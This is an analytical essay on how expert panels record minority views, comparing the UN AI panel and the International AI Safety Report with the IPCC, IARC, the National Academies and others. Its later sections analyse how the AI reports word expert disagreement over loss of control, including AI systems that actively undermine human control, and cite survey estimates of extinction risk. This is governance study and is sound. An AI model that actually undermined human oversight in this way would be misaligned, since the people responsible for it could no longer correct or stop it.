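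Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report's priorities. They argue that it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers inequality and the harms of existing systems in less depth, and so mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They are concerned that readers cannot tell whether this emphasis reflects a considered judgement or simply who was on the panel, but they do not question those members' integrity.

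The claim about thin treatment is debatable, since one of the seven working groups covered human rights and democracy and another covered culture and child safety. But the report does not explain how the panel ranked its topics, and a final go/no-go decision is a poor way to reveal disagreement about priorities, because a member could accept every sentence and still think the report emphasises the wrong things.

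Three of the researchers' five proposals are for the panel. They want it to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including how it handles minority positions and what threshold counts as consensus. They also want meeting summaries, records of deliberation and responses to expert feedback. Where members disagree, the researchers say the report should present the competing scientific views and the basis for each, using consistent language for confidence and uncertainty.

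The other two proposals are addressed to member states and the UN secretariat. One would require full declarations of panel members' interests and donors' contributions, backed by a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The other would pool funding and put a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

Bengio had explained in June that no member has a veto and that the report would state a member's disagreement at the end. This answers part of the article's first proposal, though the article does not mention it. But he left the threshold undefined, and an official who reads only the report would not learn even this much. The panel could fix that by printing the go/no-go procedure, which would take a paragraph. Publishing records of deliberation would be a much bigger step, because members might speak less freely if their employers or governments could read what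 they said.

### The case for the panel's approach

The panel had very little time. Its members, many of them strangers, first met in March 2026, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. By comparison, Oweke puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the UN's climate panel and about three years for its biodiversity panel. When two members disagree about a sentence, softening or cutting it is much quicker than writing up both positions with the evidence for each. The field also changes every few months, so a careful account of the members' disagreements could be out of date before they finished it.

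The panel's defenders can also point to its independence, since no government can amend or block its findings. At the July press briefing, Bengio argued that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example. People who had seen this happen advised the AI panel to separate the science from the policy discussion, which governments now hold at the Global Dialogue.

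This is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, but it is less relevant to whether members should publish their own dissents. A government could perhaps press a member to put the government's view in a note, but all the members have promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

The report can also be defended as preliminary, since the United Nations (2026) presented it as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned more, since its FAQ refers to an "inaugural annual report" in July 2026. The preliminary label may therefore reflect what the members could manage in the time available.

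The report is preliminary and can reasonably leave a lot out. Lack of time may explain why it does not map the panel members' disagreements, but not why it omits the go/no-go, which they had discussed in Madrid in April. Oweke, who is broadly sympathetic to the panel, thinks that its political legitimacy requires transparency about working procedures, and that its decisions before the first annual report will determine its authority. The 2027 report will be a fairer test of how the panel handles disagreement.

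It is also unclear whether the members followed the same sign-off process for their September brief on AI agents, because Bengio's account predates the brief and covers only the preliminary report.

### Two earlier designs

While governments were still negotiating the resolution, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed written rules for dissent in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a white paper for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. They recommended two main bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to government or industry would write the annual report, and a council of forty member states, elected by the General Assembly, would then approve it.

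The council would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 of its forty members, to change the experts' wording. It would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but two-thirds would be enough, so a single government could not hold it up. Any state on the council could still record its dissent in a footnote. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while rejecting particular paragraphs.

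The footnotes would have been much more precise than the UN panel's go/no-go decision, because each would have been attached to a particular passage. But only governments could have added them. The experts would have had to agree on the annual report by consensus. A norm of including "all credible positions" on each issue would have made this easier, because they would not have had to agree on which position was right, although they could still have argued over which were credible. The proposal's main weakness is that 27 governments could have rewritten a scientific finding against the experts' wishes, and the experts could not have objected in a footnote.

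An earlier paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the same Oxford initiative proposed keeping political and scientific disagreement in separate reports. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the UN produce a broad assessment every few years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write a second, annual report on the risks of advanced AI under a different institution. Governments would become more committed to the UN report's findings by arguing over them, and the scientists could work quickly without waiting for governments.

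Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely technical, scientist-led process under the UN. They thought it could dilute the content on AI risks while failing to gain the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The General Assembly nevertheless created a scientist-led panel a year later. The panel's preliminary report discusses loss of control and other severe risks at some length, which counts against the concern about dilution. The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because governments have no formal part in the drafting and cannot record their objections in the report.

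The Carnegie paper, which has 24 authors, also carries a blanket disclaimer that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point made in this paper". Such disclaimers are common in papers with many authors, so the UN panel's version is not a sign of unusual conflict. But unlike the Carnegie paper, the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly to document disagreement.

### The American objection

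The clearest recorded dissent about the panel comes from the United States government, which voted against appointing the members when the General Assembly approved them 117 to 2 in February 2026. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, explained the vote by calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

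Lovelace also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates. The Umeå researchers later criticised the panel's lack of transparency too, but they wanted to strengthen the panel, whereas the United States opposed giving the UN this role.

The vote did not record every government's position in the same detail. Ukraine said it abstained because it objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Paraguay voted against and Tunisia abstained, but the Associated Press did not report their reasons. Only 121 of the Assembly's 193 members voted or formally abstained, and the result does not show what the other 72 thought.

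Delegates from more than thirty countries and groups spoke at the June briefing, but the transcript does not include an American speaker. The two American scientists on the panel could have registered disagreement with the preliminary report, but according to Bengio, neither did.

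## How do other expert panels record minority positions?

The UN panel worked out its procedure for handling disagreement in a few months, but older expert bodies have had decades to develop theirs. Committees of the US National Academies can print a signed dissent and a signed reply. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has published a minority's reasons without naming its members. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expects its authors to describe competing views in the chapters, and governments can put their own objections on record. In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, a dissenting agency set out its view alongside the finding it disputed.

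### The IPCC's chapters and summaries

The IPCC has assessed research on climate change for governments since 1988. Scientists write its long reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers. In *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the IPCC (2013) says its plenary and working groups must "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, paragraph 10 requires them to explain differing views and, on request, record them. Differences over science go into the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go into the report of the meeting.

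Paragraph 10 covers decisions by bodies whose members are countries, so the right to have a view recorded seems to belong to governments. The scientists follow separate rules. In an appendix on procedures, the IPCC (2013) tells lead authors to identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them. The Safety Report has a similar duty to describe disagreement among researchers. But in an annex on authors' duties, the IPCC (2024) also requires lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

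Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors. If significant scientific differences remain at the end, the review editors must make sure that an annex describes them. They also submit a written report on the review. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has published a description of an equivalent role. Under the Safety Report's 2024 rules, the Chair settles disputes and has the final say over how the text describes them.

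After accepting a report, the IPCC also publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. A persistent reader can therefore find an objection that didn't change the report and see why the authors rejected it. Few policymakers will search through this material for a report of more than 2,000 pages, but researchers and journalists can.

The summaries follow a different procedure, in which government delegates go through each one line by line with the scientists who wrote it present. The IPCC (2014) has said that the scientists have "the last word" on any change governments propose. The written procedures are less clear about this, because they leave approval to the governments and state only that the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the main report.

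In practice, authors and governments can probably block each other. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, and a government can refuse to approve the original sentence. If neither gives way, the easiest solution is to drop the sentence, and someone who reads only the summary then sees neither the finding nor the objection.

John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's leadership, wrote in 2007 that no wording in the summaries had changed for political or ideological reasons. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, quotes this claim and notes that social scientists have increasingly challenged it. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), says that line-by-line approval secures political support from governments but is slow and may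 affect what a summary emphasises or softens.

### Richard Tol and the "alarmist" summary

In September 2013, Richard Tol, a Dutch economist at the University of Sussex, left the team drafting an IPCC summary on the impacts of climate change. He gave that date in an essay excerpted in *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry, 2014). News of his departure came out in late March 2014, a few days before the summary was published.

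Tol told Reuters that "the drafts became too alarmist" (*Why one economist pulled out of new UN climate change report*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2014). He thought the IPCC emphasised the risks of climate change far more than the opportunities to adapt to it. The draft had 70 authors, and he acknowledged that some of the others strongly disagreed with him.

Tol did not leave the IPCC process altogether. According to the IPCC, he took an active part in the approval meeting in March 2014 and agreed with the final wording of every statement related to his chapter. He therefore objected mainly to the balance of the whole summary, much as Ciarán Seoighe complained about the tone of the interim Safety Report ten years later.

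The IPCC's rules offered no obvious way to record such an objection. Paragraph 10 did not clearly give Tol the right to have his view recorded, because he was an author and not a government. The duty to describe disparate views would have helped him if researchers had published competing answers to a specific question, but they are unlikely to have published on whether a draft summary gives too much space to risk. He left the team and later explained his reasons to reporters.

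Readers learned Tol's name and the reason for his objection from the press. By 6 April the IPCC was responding to a *Mail on Sunday* article that alleged errors in papers by Tol that the report cited, and exaggeration in the summary. The newspaper had quoted the summary as saying that climate change will "increase risks of violent conflicts". The summary said that climate change can do this indirectly, by amplifying factors such as poverty and economic shocks. A short note in the report, in Tol's own words, would have kept his complaint separate from the newspaper's.

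Tol's departure shows that one well-informed author found the drafts too alarmist, but it doesn't show that he was right. Similarly, Seoighe's note records an objection to the report but doesn't show that the objection is correct, even though the note appears in the report itself.

### When governments cannot agree on a summary

Paragraph 10 lets governments approve an IPCC text despite a disagreement, but only if they want a text. In October 2025, governments met in Nairobi to approve the summary of the seventh Global Environment Outlook, the UN Environment Programme's main scientific assessment, but failed to agree on several points, including fossil fuels. Robert Watson, one of the assessment's co-chairs, blamed a small number of countries. The programme published the scientists' full report in December without a government-approved summary.

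The scientists' findings survived because they did not depend on governments approving the summary. But governments were left without a short text that they had all accepted and could cite in negotiations. The two-thirds rule in Morse, Trager and Lall's proposal for a UN panel on AI would have reduced this risk. The actual UN panel avoids it because governments do not approve its text, and the Safety Report avoids it because the Chair can publish without consensus.

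### The cancer agency and mobile phones

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether something can cause cancer. In its current rules, the IARC (2019) defines consensus as "broad agreement among the Working Group, but not necessarily unanimity". The chair may poll the members when consensus is not apparent. If members disagree substantially about the science, the evaluation follows the consensus, but the published text may summarise the alternative interpretations, the reasoning behind each and roughly how much support each had.

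The word "may" leaves the decision to the working group, so an IARC member has no individual right to a printed dissent. The agency doesn't release drafts either, saying they could mislead readers about the eventual consensus. People with a relevant conflict of interest can attend as invited specialists but take no part in the evaluation. On the UN panel, by contrast, members from AI companies have the same right to dissent as academics.

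In May 2011, a working group met in Lyon for eight days to assess radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, the kind that mobile phones emit. It classified them as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B in the agency's scheme). The classification describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The group worked under an earlier version of the rules.

The members disagreed about the evidence from studies of people. Most thought it "limited", meaning that a causal link was credible but they could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. They relied mainly on two case-control studies, which compared the past phone use of people with and without brain tumours. A minority thought the evidence "inadequate" to support any conclusion about a causal link.

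This disagreement over terms could have changed the classification. Under the 2019 criteria, limited evidence in humans is enough for Group 2B. An agent with inadequate human evidence and only limited animal evidence falls into Group 3, "not classifiable", unless there is strong evidence of a biological mechanism. The working group judged the animal evidence to be limited, and Kurt Straif, the head of the programme, described the evidence of genetic damage as weak. By these criteria, the minority's view would probably have led to a headline that phones were "not classifiable" instead of "possibly carcinogenic".

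IARC's *Non-Ionizing Radiation, Part 2* (2013) ends its evaluation with a paragraph on the minority's view. The minority pointed to inconsistency between the two case-control studies and the lack of an exposure-response relationship in the larger one, INTERPHONE. They also noted that a nationwide Danish cohort study had found no increase in the relevant tumours, and that glioma rates had not risen in parallel with phone use. The preceding paragraph, on the same page, gives the majority's reasoning, including its criticism that a large cohort study lacked information on how much people used their phones.

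But they cannot tell how many people held each view. The text refers only to "the majority" and "a minority", which in a group of thirty could mean a vote of 16 to 14 or 29 to 1. The group's earlier journal summary, quoted by the cancer news site ecancer, was slightly more informative, attributing the minority view to "a few members".

Microwave News' *IARC* (2011), an article in a specialist newsletter, reported six holdouts near the end of the meeting but only one vote against the classification. Another member, Peter Inskip of the US National Cancer Institute, had left before the final vote. An institute spokesperson confirmed this and said that he would join a small group in a minority opinion. Those at the meeting agreed to keep the lone dissenter's name secret. Microwave News' *IARC Publishes Rationale for RF as Possible Human Carcinogen* noted that the full evaluation, published two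 years later, contained no signed minority statement.

The 2013 article named Maria Blettner of the University of Mainz as having reportedly disagreed, and in 2021 the newsletter identified her as the person who had voted against. Leaving names out of a report therefore only partly protects dissenters' anonymity when the list of participants is short and public.

The published evaluation also records dissent from only one side. Some members told Microwave News that there had been a little support for the stronger classification, "probably carcinogenic", but that it had not gone far. The evaluation does not mention this, so a reader would conclude that all the dissenters thought the agency had gone too far.

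### A signed dissent and a signed reply

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government, give each committee member a stronger right to dissent than IARC does. Their guides, reprinted in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), state that a member who disagrees with the consensus has "the right to issue a dissenting opinion". One of the guides, a booklet revised in 2005, advises committees to seek consensus, but not if doing so would substantially weaken their conclusions. It suggests that explaining a disagreement may be more useful than agreeing on something so limited that it helps nobody.

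Most committees still end up unanimous. They have roughly 10 to 20 members, deliberate in private, and usually take between six months and two years. Anonymous outside experts review every report, and the committee must respond to their comments but need not accept them. The comments are confidential, so the public sees less of the ordinary back-and-forth than it does at the IPCC.

A 2011 report on preventive health care for women shows how the right works. The new Affordable Care Act required private insurers to cover certain preventive services at no charge to patients. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, had about six months to recommend which further services for women the government should consider. All of its 16 members except Anthony Lo Sasso supported the recommendations.

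Lo Sasso's dissent appears under his name in an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Preventive Services for Women* (2011). He wanted the committee to recommend no services beyond those already in the law until someone had systematically reviewed the evidence. The committee had used four categories of evidence, from high-quality systematic reviews to guidelines from professional organisations. Lo Sasso objected that it had not specified how much weight each category received, which made it impossible to tell why one service passed and another failed. He described the process as a mix of objective and subjective judgements "filtered through a lens of advocacy".

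He also had room to propose an alternative. Suppose a preventive service costs P and reduces the probability of an expensive illness from p₁ to p₂, and treating that illness costs E. The service is then cost-effective, in his terms, if

(p₁ − p₂) × E > P.

For example (with invented numbers), a $50 test that reduces the chance of a $10,000 hospital stay from 3% to 2% saves an average of $100 in hospital costs, so it passes. Lo Sasso conceded in a footnote that the law barred the committee from considering cost, and said he had included cost only to illustrate a higher standard.

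The chair and the other 14 members signed a reply that directly follows the dissent. They wrote that the committee had agreed at its first meeting that cost was outside its task, and that it should not try to duplicate other bodies' review processes. They added that no other member shared Lo Sasso's opinion that the recommendations lacked a sound basis in evidence.

The reply is strong on cost but weak on the other points. It says the dissent makes inaccurate statements about the committee's process but doesn't identify them, and it doesn't explain how the committee weighted its four categories of evidence. Readers can see these gaps because both texts are published. They also know exactly how the committee split, which neither IARC's evaluation nor the UN panel's disclaimer reveals.

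A dissent in an appendix is easy to miss. The Institute of Medicine partly dealt with this by noting, in a footnote to the chapter on the committee's methods, that one member's dissenting comments are at the back. The interim Safety Report's page of differing views is also near the back.

National Academies reports often recommend policies, as this one did, while the Safety Report and the UN panel do not. That makes dissent more likely at the Academies, because members can disagree about what to do as well as about what the evidence shows. But Lo Sasso complained mostly about how the committee had handled evidence in the time available, and a member of either AI body could make a similar complaint.

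### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

US intelligence agencies write joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates. The National Security Act requires the National Intelligence Council to produce these estimates and to include alternative views held by parts of the intelligence community. The dissenter is an agency rather than an individual analyst.

The October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in an alternative view. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was probably making at least a limited effort to get them, but it did not find a compelling case that Iraq had an integrated, comprehensive programme.

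The bureau also explained why it disagreed with the other agencies. Much of the majority's case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the bureau thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. In an annex, it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Department of Energy shared the bureau's doubts about the tubes but still thought that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

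This is the most precise of the recorded dissents, because it shows which agency disagreed, which finding it disputed and which piece of evidence the dispute depended on. The bureau was also much closer to the truth on the nuclear question. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. But the bureau did not dissent from the estimate's mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

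The public did not see the dissent at the time because the estimate was classified. An unclassified paper that the government released the same month mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not identify the State Department's bureau or include its broader doubts about the nuclear programme. The White House released those doubts only in July 2003, after the invasion.

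A dissent can therefore disappear when someone shortens a document for a wider audience. The same could happen to an AI assessment, since many officials will read a summary, a press release or a colleague's briefing instead of the full text.

### Votes on the EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel of AI experts, unlike the UN's, must have written rules on voting. The European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) also requires the panel to publish its rules of procedure on a dedicated website and review them at least every two years. Outsiders can therefore find out what counts as agreement on the EU panel, which is still unclear for the UN panel.

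But Article 8 does not require the panel to publish the result of a vote or the minority's reasons. Even if the panel publishes the result, the figures may mislead. The silence procedure, for instance, does not distinguish members who agree with a text from those who had no time to read it.

### How the two AI assessments compare

The Safety Report's 2024 rules were fairly generous on paper. They entitled advisers to a note recording their disagreement, whereas IARC lets the working group decide whether to allow one. The National Academies' rule is the closest match, but it gives this right to the people who write the report, while the Safety Report gave it only to the people who advise on it. The UN panel extends the right to all its authors, although, as Bengio described it, a dissent there follows from a decision on the whole text rather than an objection to one finding.

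IARC's format may suit the Safety Report's advisers best, since readers could mistake an official's signed objection for a government's position. An unsigned paragraph beside the disputed finding, stating the minority's reasons and how many members held the view, would largely prevent this mistake. It would not guarantee anonymity, as Blettner's case shows, and readers would find it harder to judge whether a dissenter has relevant expertise or a conflict of interest.

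The National Academies' format suits the UN panel better, because the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and many already take public positions on AI. The format also lets the majority publish a reply, whereas nobody published one to Seoighe. Writing a reply would take time, which the panel has been short of, but the reply to Lo Sasso is only one paragraph long.

None of these formats handles objections to tone very well. IARC and the intelligence agencies attach dissent to individual findings, while Tol and Seoighe objected to the overall impression left by many individually acceptable sentences. A free-form dissent like Lo Sasso's could accommodate such a complaint, as long as the dissenter identified the passages and suggested better wording.

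The table compares the procedures. The IPCC has two rows because its chapters and summaries follow different rules.

| Body | Who may dissent | Are names and reasons published? | Where the dissent appears | Is it answered? | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC chapters | Authors report competing views; reviewers can object in comments | Reasons, yes; the rules do not require dissenters' names | Chapter or annex; comments on the website | Authors respond to comments | Lead authors, subject to acceptance by governments |
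| IPCC summaries | Governments | Views explained, and recorded on request | Scientific document or meeting report | Not specified | Governments approve each line; the IPCC says scientists decide on changes |
| IARC | Working group members, if the group includes their view | Reasons but no names in 2011 | Beside the majority's reasoning | No separate reply in 2011 | Working group, by consensus |
| National Academies | Any committee member | Both in 2011 | Appendix, with a footnote in the main text | Yes, in a signed reply in 2011 | Committee, after outside review |
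| US intelligence estimate, 2002 | Intelligence agencies | Agency and reasons, but classified at first | With the key judgements and in an annex | No separate reply | Director of Central Intelligence |
| EU scientific panel | Members can vote | Not specified in Article 8 | Not specified in Article 8 | Not specified in Article 8 | Members, under their voting rules |
| Safety Report, 2024 rules | Members of the advisory panel | Both in the only known case | Footnote or appendix | No reply in 2024 | Chair |
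| UN panel | Any of the forty members | Not yet used | End of the report | Not specified | Majority of members |

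## How does disagreement show up in the wording of the findings?

Most of the disagreement in the AI assessments appears in their ordinary sentences, not on a separate page of differing views. Phrases such as "some experts" and "no consensus" show policymakers that researchers are divided, but usually not how many people hold each view, who they are or why they hold it. One example is loss of control, which roughly means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. All three editions of the Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report discuss it, each in different wording.

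### Loss of control in four documents

Bengio's interim edition of May 2024 sorts experts into three groups: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who saw "low-likelihood risks" that deserved attention because of their severity. It calls the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious" and explains that the disagreement is hard to resolve because researchers have no agreed method for estimating that likelihood or for predicting when the relevant capabilities might exist.

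The UK Government's January 2025 edition keeps the three groups but changes "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" and adds a time limit to the question, "within the next several years". The new word suggests a higher likelihood, even though a shorter period should lower anyone's estimate. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether opinion shifted in the eight months between the editions or the writers simply preferred the new word.

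*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes only two groups: experts who find loss of control implausible, and experts who find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, given how severe it could be. This edition no longer includes the time limit or a separate group for people who considered loss of control simply likely. Someone who puts the risk at 2% now belongs to the same group as someone who puts it at 80%.

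The 2026 edition, however, explains more fully why experts disagree. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and how people will deploy them. It also distinguishes sceptics who think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities from those who think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A jump in capabilities should worry the first group, but the second would need to see monitoring fail before changing their minds.

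The same passage cites six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible, so readers can identify some of the experts. But these counts don't measure opinion among researchers, because people who think a scenario is absurd seldom write papers about it.

The three editions define loss of control differently, so an expert could have given a different probability for each one without changing their beliefs. In 2024 it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once they were clearly causing harm. In 2025 it meant that there was no clear path to regaining control, and in 2026 it meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 section also concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine control and mostly leaves out cases where people gradually hand over too many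 decisions.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. The panel does not mention any split among experts on this question, though it several times cites the 2026 Safety Report, which describes one.

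"Grows significantly" commits the panel to a direction but not to a level of risk, although it sounds more alarming than "varies greatly". It could describe a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 5% to 20%. A member who thought the risk was tiny and one who thought it was the most important problem in the field could both accept the sentence.

| Document | Groups of experts | Period | Reasons given for the disagreement |
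|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, May 2024 | Implausible; likely; "low-likelihood" but severe | None | Pace of progress; whether safeguards will be ready; no agreed method |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Implausible; likely; "modest-likelihood" but severe | "Next several years" | Experts interpret the existing evidence differently |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention | None | Capabilities, behaviour and deployment |
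| UN panel, July 2026 | None described | None | None |

### What "some experts" can mean

None of these passages gives the number of experts in each group. "Some" could mean three people or half the field, and so could "a subset of researchers," the interim edition's phrase for those who think that loss of control deserves consideration.

The wording sometimes indicates roughly how many experts hold a view. In its chapter on jobs, Bengio's interim edition reports that "many economists" expected new jobs to offset the losses, partly or completely, and that economists considered a dramatic collapse in demand for labour "relatively fringe". These terms are imprecise, but a minister can tell from them which view is in the minority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers only to "some" economists and "others", so readers can't tell whether the fringe view had gained support or the writers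 had stopped estimating its support.

The phrase "some experts" also doesn't show who the experts are. The Safety Report's own Chair, Bengio, is one of those who take loss of control seriously. In February 2025, a month after the first full edition, he and several co-authors published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that if companies build the highly general AI they are planning, there are "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" that endanger humanity's whole future. They write that "a large number of AI researchers" think the harm could extend to human extinction, where the Safety Report's wording would be "some experts". There are good reasons to keep the Chair's opinion out of a neutral synthesis, but because he has the final say over the wording, readers who know his opinion can judge that wording better.

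The groups can also overlap. An expert who puts loss of control at 1% might call it implausible and still think that a 1% chance of catastrophe merits attention, which would place that expert in both groups in the 2026 edition. The interim edition has a similar problem with the speed of progress, where some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely" and others think that extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". One person can consistently believe that a slowdown is most likely and that rapid progress is possible, so the disagreement may be partly a difference of emphasis.

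"No consensus" is even less informative. The interim edition uses it in a heading about how to predict progress in AI. If consensus means near-unanimity, the phrase covers both an even split among experts and a split of 85% to 15%, which a government would want to treat differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) introduces the January 2025 wording about loss of control as "a lack of expert consensus". It then quotes the three groups in full, but a summary might easily keep only that phrase. The document sensibly concludes from the disagreement that researchers need better methods for assessing the risk.

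Vague wording can also hide disagreement from the people who write it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The members of an AI panel who approve "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a phrase in the UN panel's executive summary, could easily disagree as widely, because "may" excludes only a probability of zero.

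In the writers' defence, they often have nothing more precise to report. A writer who has read forty papers about loss of control knows the arguments but not how many of the world's AI researchers accept each one, so "most" or "few" would be a guess. The interim edition also cautions that expert opinion cannot replace research, which is a fair warning about a risk nobody has yet observed in its severe form.

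### The IPCC's fixed vocabulary

The IPCC tries to solve the problem by defining its terms. Its 2010 guidance for authors, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, separates how likely an outcome is from how well supported a finding is, and assigns a range of probabilities to each word for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
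| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale from very low to very high. Their confidence depends on how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far that evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the guidance is to report those two ratings and not assign a confidence level.

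The interim Safety Report's wording is less precise than the IPCC's scale. On that scale, the experts who thought loss of control "likely" would have to mean a probability of at least 66%. "Low-likelihood" could mean anything from "unlikely" (at most 33%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%), so writers using the scale would have had to ask which was meant.

The vocabulary also lets readers follow a disagreement over time. In 2013, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It declined to give a best estimate because, according to a footnote in the summary, the lines of evidence did not agree on a value. In 2021, it gave a best estimate of 3°C and a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Readers can see from the ranges how much the uncertainty shrank, but they cannot make that kind of comparison with the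 Safety Report's move from "low" to "modest".

Calibrated terms would help less with loss of control than with climate sensitivity. The accurate label today would probably be "limited evidence, low agreement". That is clearer than "varies greatly" because it separates a shortage of evidence from a conflict over its meaning, but readers still couldn't tell how many experts are on each side. Calling loss of control "unlikely" would attach a probability range to a judgement that no agreed method supports. The UN panel's preliminary report has a simpler problem. It uses "likely" and "may" throughout without defining them, which a short table of definitions would fix.

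### Scenarios and lists of gaps

The Safety Report has tried two other ways of presenting disagreement. One is to use scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. This lets the report cover different expert views without deciding which are right, and a government can consider what it would do in each case. But scenarios presented side by side look equally probable unless the report states otherwise, and a view that almost nobody holds can get as much space as the mainstream one.

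Scenarios that vary only the speed of AI progress can also miss most of the disagreement among experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a large forecasting exercise about AI's economic effects, which included economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and people with a strong forecasting record. Most of the disagreement among the experts remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it.

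Lists of evidence gaps show what researchers would need to find out. For loss of control, the 2026 Safety Report lists a lack of uncertainty estimates and detailed threat modelling, and the difficulty of deciding how risky a system must be before safeguards should be mandatory. Such a list is useful to research funders, and a panel can easily agree on it because people who expect catastrophe and people who dismiss it can both want better threat models. For the same reason, the list reveals very little about what panel members currently believe.

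The UN panel's list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions includes productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, and the environment, but not loss of control. The panel presents these only as examples, so the omission does not mean it considers the question settled. Elsewhere in the report, it describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem. Still, a reader who checked only the list would not learn that experts are divided over loss of control, one of the most serious risks in the report.

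### Publishing the spread of answers

A survey can show how widely experts disagree and roughly where the middle of their views lies, which the phrase "some experts" does not. The UN panel's report does something close to this for economics, where forecasts differ enormously. It describes conservative forecasts in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, intermediate ones in which it raises GDP by 5% to 7% over the same period, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It also gives the median from the forecasting exercise, about 1.2% a year by 2030 for the United States, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but the footnote seems to describe total productivity growth. The report has no such figures for loss of control.

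It could have used existing surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports one of the largest, and Bengio and his co-authors cite it in their 2025 paper. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals answered questions about the future of AI. Randomly assigned groups saw different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

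When respondents were asked about future AI advances causing this outcome, their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When they were asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question.

Respondents who gave very high answers pulled the means above the medians. "Some experts think the risk is substantial" would be true of this sample, but so would "half of the experts put the risk at 5% or less", at least for the more general question. A policymaker who read only the first sentence would get a very different impression from one who read only the second.

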